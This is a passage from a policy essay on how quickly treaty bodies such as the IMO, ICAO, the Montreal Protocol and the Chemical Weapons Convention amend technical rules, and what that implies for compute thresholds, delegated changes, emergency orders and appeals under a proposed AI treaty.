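The whole process normally takes at least two years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used it to write security rules for ships and ports. The IMO's Assembly ordered a review in November 2001, a conference adopted the rules in December 2002, and they took effect in July 2004. That was fast for a treaty with more than 100 members, but it was still almost three years after the attacks.

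If an AI treaty copied the tonnage rule and let objectors with half of the world's computing power block a change, the United States could probably block every change alone, given its share of the largest AI supercomputers. But without such a rule, governments with no AI industry could outvote the countries where companies build the models, and the outvoted countries might leave the treaty.

Frequent rule changes can also make it hard for companies to plan. The IMO now normally brings changes to SOLAS into force only once every four years, to give shipbuilders and owners time to prepare. AI developers could adapt faster, since a new test doesn't require rebuilding physical equipment, but a small company would still struggle with a rule that changed every few months.

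### Aviation and the ozone layer

Aviation's ICAO can act faster on paper. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of states object within a set period of at least three months. A state that can't comply may notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

In practice, airlines and regulators often need much longer to prepare. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. In February 2015, an ICAO conference recommended that airlines track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans. The Council adopted the standard that November, but it did not apply until November 2018. The Council moved faster when the danger seemed more urgent. On 22 February 2016, it banned cargo shipments of lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft, effective 1 April, 39 days later. The Council described the ban as temporary, but it had no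 end date and was still in force years later.

The right to notify differences makes standards easier to adopt, and it does little harm when a foreign airline's departure from a minor standard affects few people. Applying the same right to the most important frontier AI rules would be dangerous, because a state could stay in the treaty while letting its developers skip the tests that mattered most.

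The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a quicker procedure for changing the limits on substances it already controls. Members can make these changes by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. In March 2007, governments proposed a faster phase-out of HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They agreed on it in September, and it took effect in May 2008.

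Adding a new group of substances takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2009, governments first proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced some ozone-destroying chemicals. They adopted the amendment in 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. The comparison suggests that an AI treaty should cover a broad class of dangerous abilities from the start. Its members could then adjust the thresholds within that class without negotiating a new agreement each time a different danger appeared.

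### The first change to the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members change technical matters without ratification. A single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it, and if it passes, every country that voted for it must ratify it. An objection to a technical change only sends the proposal to the next annual conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority.

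Even so, the schedules stayed the same for 23 years. Rumours of Soviet nerve agents called novichoks had circulated for much of that time. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but could not verify what had been published about them. Then, on 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The change took more than two years from that point:

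| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Several governments suggest action, but none makes a formal proposal |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of nerve agents |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the change |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects a separate Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision, and Burundi to the second |
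| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference adopts both proposals, after Russia has revised its own |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Kelle describes most of these steps, and guidance from the OPCW (2020) gives the final date. The process took 600 days from the first formal proposal. Without objections, it would have taken about 360: 90 for the Council to consider the proposal, 90 for members to object, and 180 for them to prepare. The objections therefore added about eight months, although they led to a compromise that Russia supported. No country had to ratify the result, as the OPCW (2019) confirmed when the conference adopted it.

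More than seven months of the delay came before the procedure had begun. Kelle notes that the governments calling for a change in April didn't fully understand that one of them had to submit a formal request. Russia wanted the head of the OPCW to draft the change, but the treaty lets only member states propose one. An AI authority could save time by letting its scientific staff propose changes, since they would probably see a new danger first. States would still decide whether to adopt each change.

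### How the intervals compare with AI

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and o3, a much stronger one, in April 2025. If seven months is a typical gap between generations, developers would have produced almost three in the 600 days it took to change the chemical schedules.

The effect on a compute threshold is easier to calculate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues' figure implies, then a threshold that was right when someone proposed it would be too high by the time it took effect:

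| Change | From first formal step to effect | How far too high the threshold would be |
|---|---|---|
| Faster end to HCFCs | 14 months | 3.6 times |
| New chemicals on Schedule 1 | 20 months | 6 times |
| Security of ships and ports | 31 months | 17 times |
| Tracking of aircraft | 45 months | About 60 times |

The rate is uncertain, but at the slower rate of 1.9 times a year that Patel and Han's results imply, a 20-month delay would leave the threshold about three times too high. Even the quickest of these procedures would be too slow to keep a fixed threshold up to date. Negotiators could allow for the delay by setting a threshold that falls automatically on agreed dates, or by letting someone change it between meetings.

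### Delegating technical changes

Some treaties already leave details to a smaller body. The IAEA's Board can raise the amounts of nuclear material that countries may exempt, as long as the new amounts apply to everyone. An AI treaty could give a scientific board similar power over test methods and thresholds.

A compute threshold determines which companies are regulated. If the board could lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, it could bring in hundreds of developers that no government had agreed to regulate. States could keep control by limiting how much the board can change the threshold. They might allow changes of up to a factor of three each year, enough to keep pace with the faster estimate of efficiency gains, and require a vote for anything larger.

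These smaller changes could take effect three months after they are proposed. The board would publish a proposal with its evidence, take comments for 30 days and give states another 30 days to object. The change would take effect 30 days later unless a quarter of the members objected, in which case the proposal would go to a vote within a month. One country could not then cause the kind of delay that Russia and Burundi did.

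The drawback would be weaker consent. A government with two AI specialists may stay silent only because they had no time to read the proposal. A small country already following several sets of AI talks could easily miss a 30-day deadline. The authority could pay for a shared team of advisers for such countries, and set longer deadlines for changes that would create new duties.

An authority could act faster when a change only removes a burden. The saxitoxin rule delayed food tests for two and a half years while governments discussed an obvious correction. The authority could grant relief from a rule like this immediately, for six months, while states considered making it permanent. It should refuse if the relief would allow something irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous model's parameters.

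### Reviews and expiry dates

Governments may review a rule on schedule and still leave it unchanged. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention review it about every five years, and the first three reviews passed without a change to the chemical schedules. The Montreal Protocol's reviews have been more productive. Expert panels must assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and governments use their findings to decide on adjustments. Four years is too long for AI, but an annual assessment by the UN's scientific panel could serve the same purpose. It would work better if the authority had to respond to each recommendation within a fixed time.

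An expiry date is stronger, because a rule lapses unless someone renews it. That protects developers from outdated burdens, but it also lets whoever can block the renewal end the rule. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal, and its mandate ended in November. The following June, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. This was possible because no country has a veto there.

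Expiry dates are therefore much safer when a majority can renew the rule. They suit compute thresholds and waiting periods, which depend on facts that change quickly. The authority's right to inspect developers and the duty to report serious incidents should be permanent, because a hostile government would have the most to gain from letting them lapse. Frequent expiry dates would also make investment harder to plan. A developer deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends. A new threshold should therefore not apply to a run that has already begun, unless tests reveal a serious danger.

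### Emergency orders and appeals

Treaties can require very fast decisions by setting deadlines. A country attacked with chemical weapons can ask the OPCW for help. The organisation must start to investigate within 24 hours and normally finish within another 72. Its Council then meets within 24 hours and decides by simple majority within the next 24, so a decision normally comes within six days of the request. Sending help is less controversial than stopping a company's work, but the example shows that a large organisation doesn't have to be slow.

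An AI authority could have the same six days to decide whether to suspend a model. In a graver emergency, its director could issue an order immediately, but it would lapse after six days unless the council confirmed it. The IAEA's model agreement has a related rule. If the Board decides a government must act urgently so that inspectors can verify its nuclear material, the Board can call for that action even while the agency and the government are still in dispute.

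Another WTO agreement, on food safety and animal and plant health, allows a government to restrict a product before the scientific evidence is sufficient, but the government must then seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An AI treaty should set that deadline in days, because without a fixed deadline a temporary restriction can last for years, as ICAO's battery ban has.

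The IAEA's model agreement also provides for appeals. Each side appoints one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the tribunal's decisions are binding. If one side fails to appoint an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so, which prevents a government from stalling. But governments were unwilling to let three arbitrators overrule the Board's most serious finding, that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, so the tribunal cannot review it.

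An AI treaty should allow appeals against every order, including emergency ones, because a wrong suspension could ruin a small developer. The order would stay in force during the appeal, so that a developer could not keep a dangerous model on sale by appealing. To limit the damage from a wrong order, a standing panel could have 14 days to decide. The panel would include technical experts cleared to see secret evidence. Appeals against routine decisions, such as a model's assigned tier, could take 60 days.

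A right of appeal also has drawbacks. Large companies can afford better lawyers, and might appeal against every decision until the authority stopped trying to regulate them. Charging the losing side for the panel's time, in proportion to its revenue, would discourage this without deterring a start-up that had a good case. The panel would also need the power to order compensation, because a developer that wins after 14 days has still lost two weeks of sales, and an authority that never has to compensate developers for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them.
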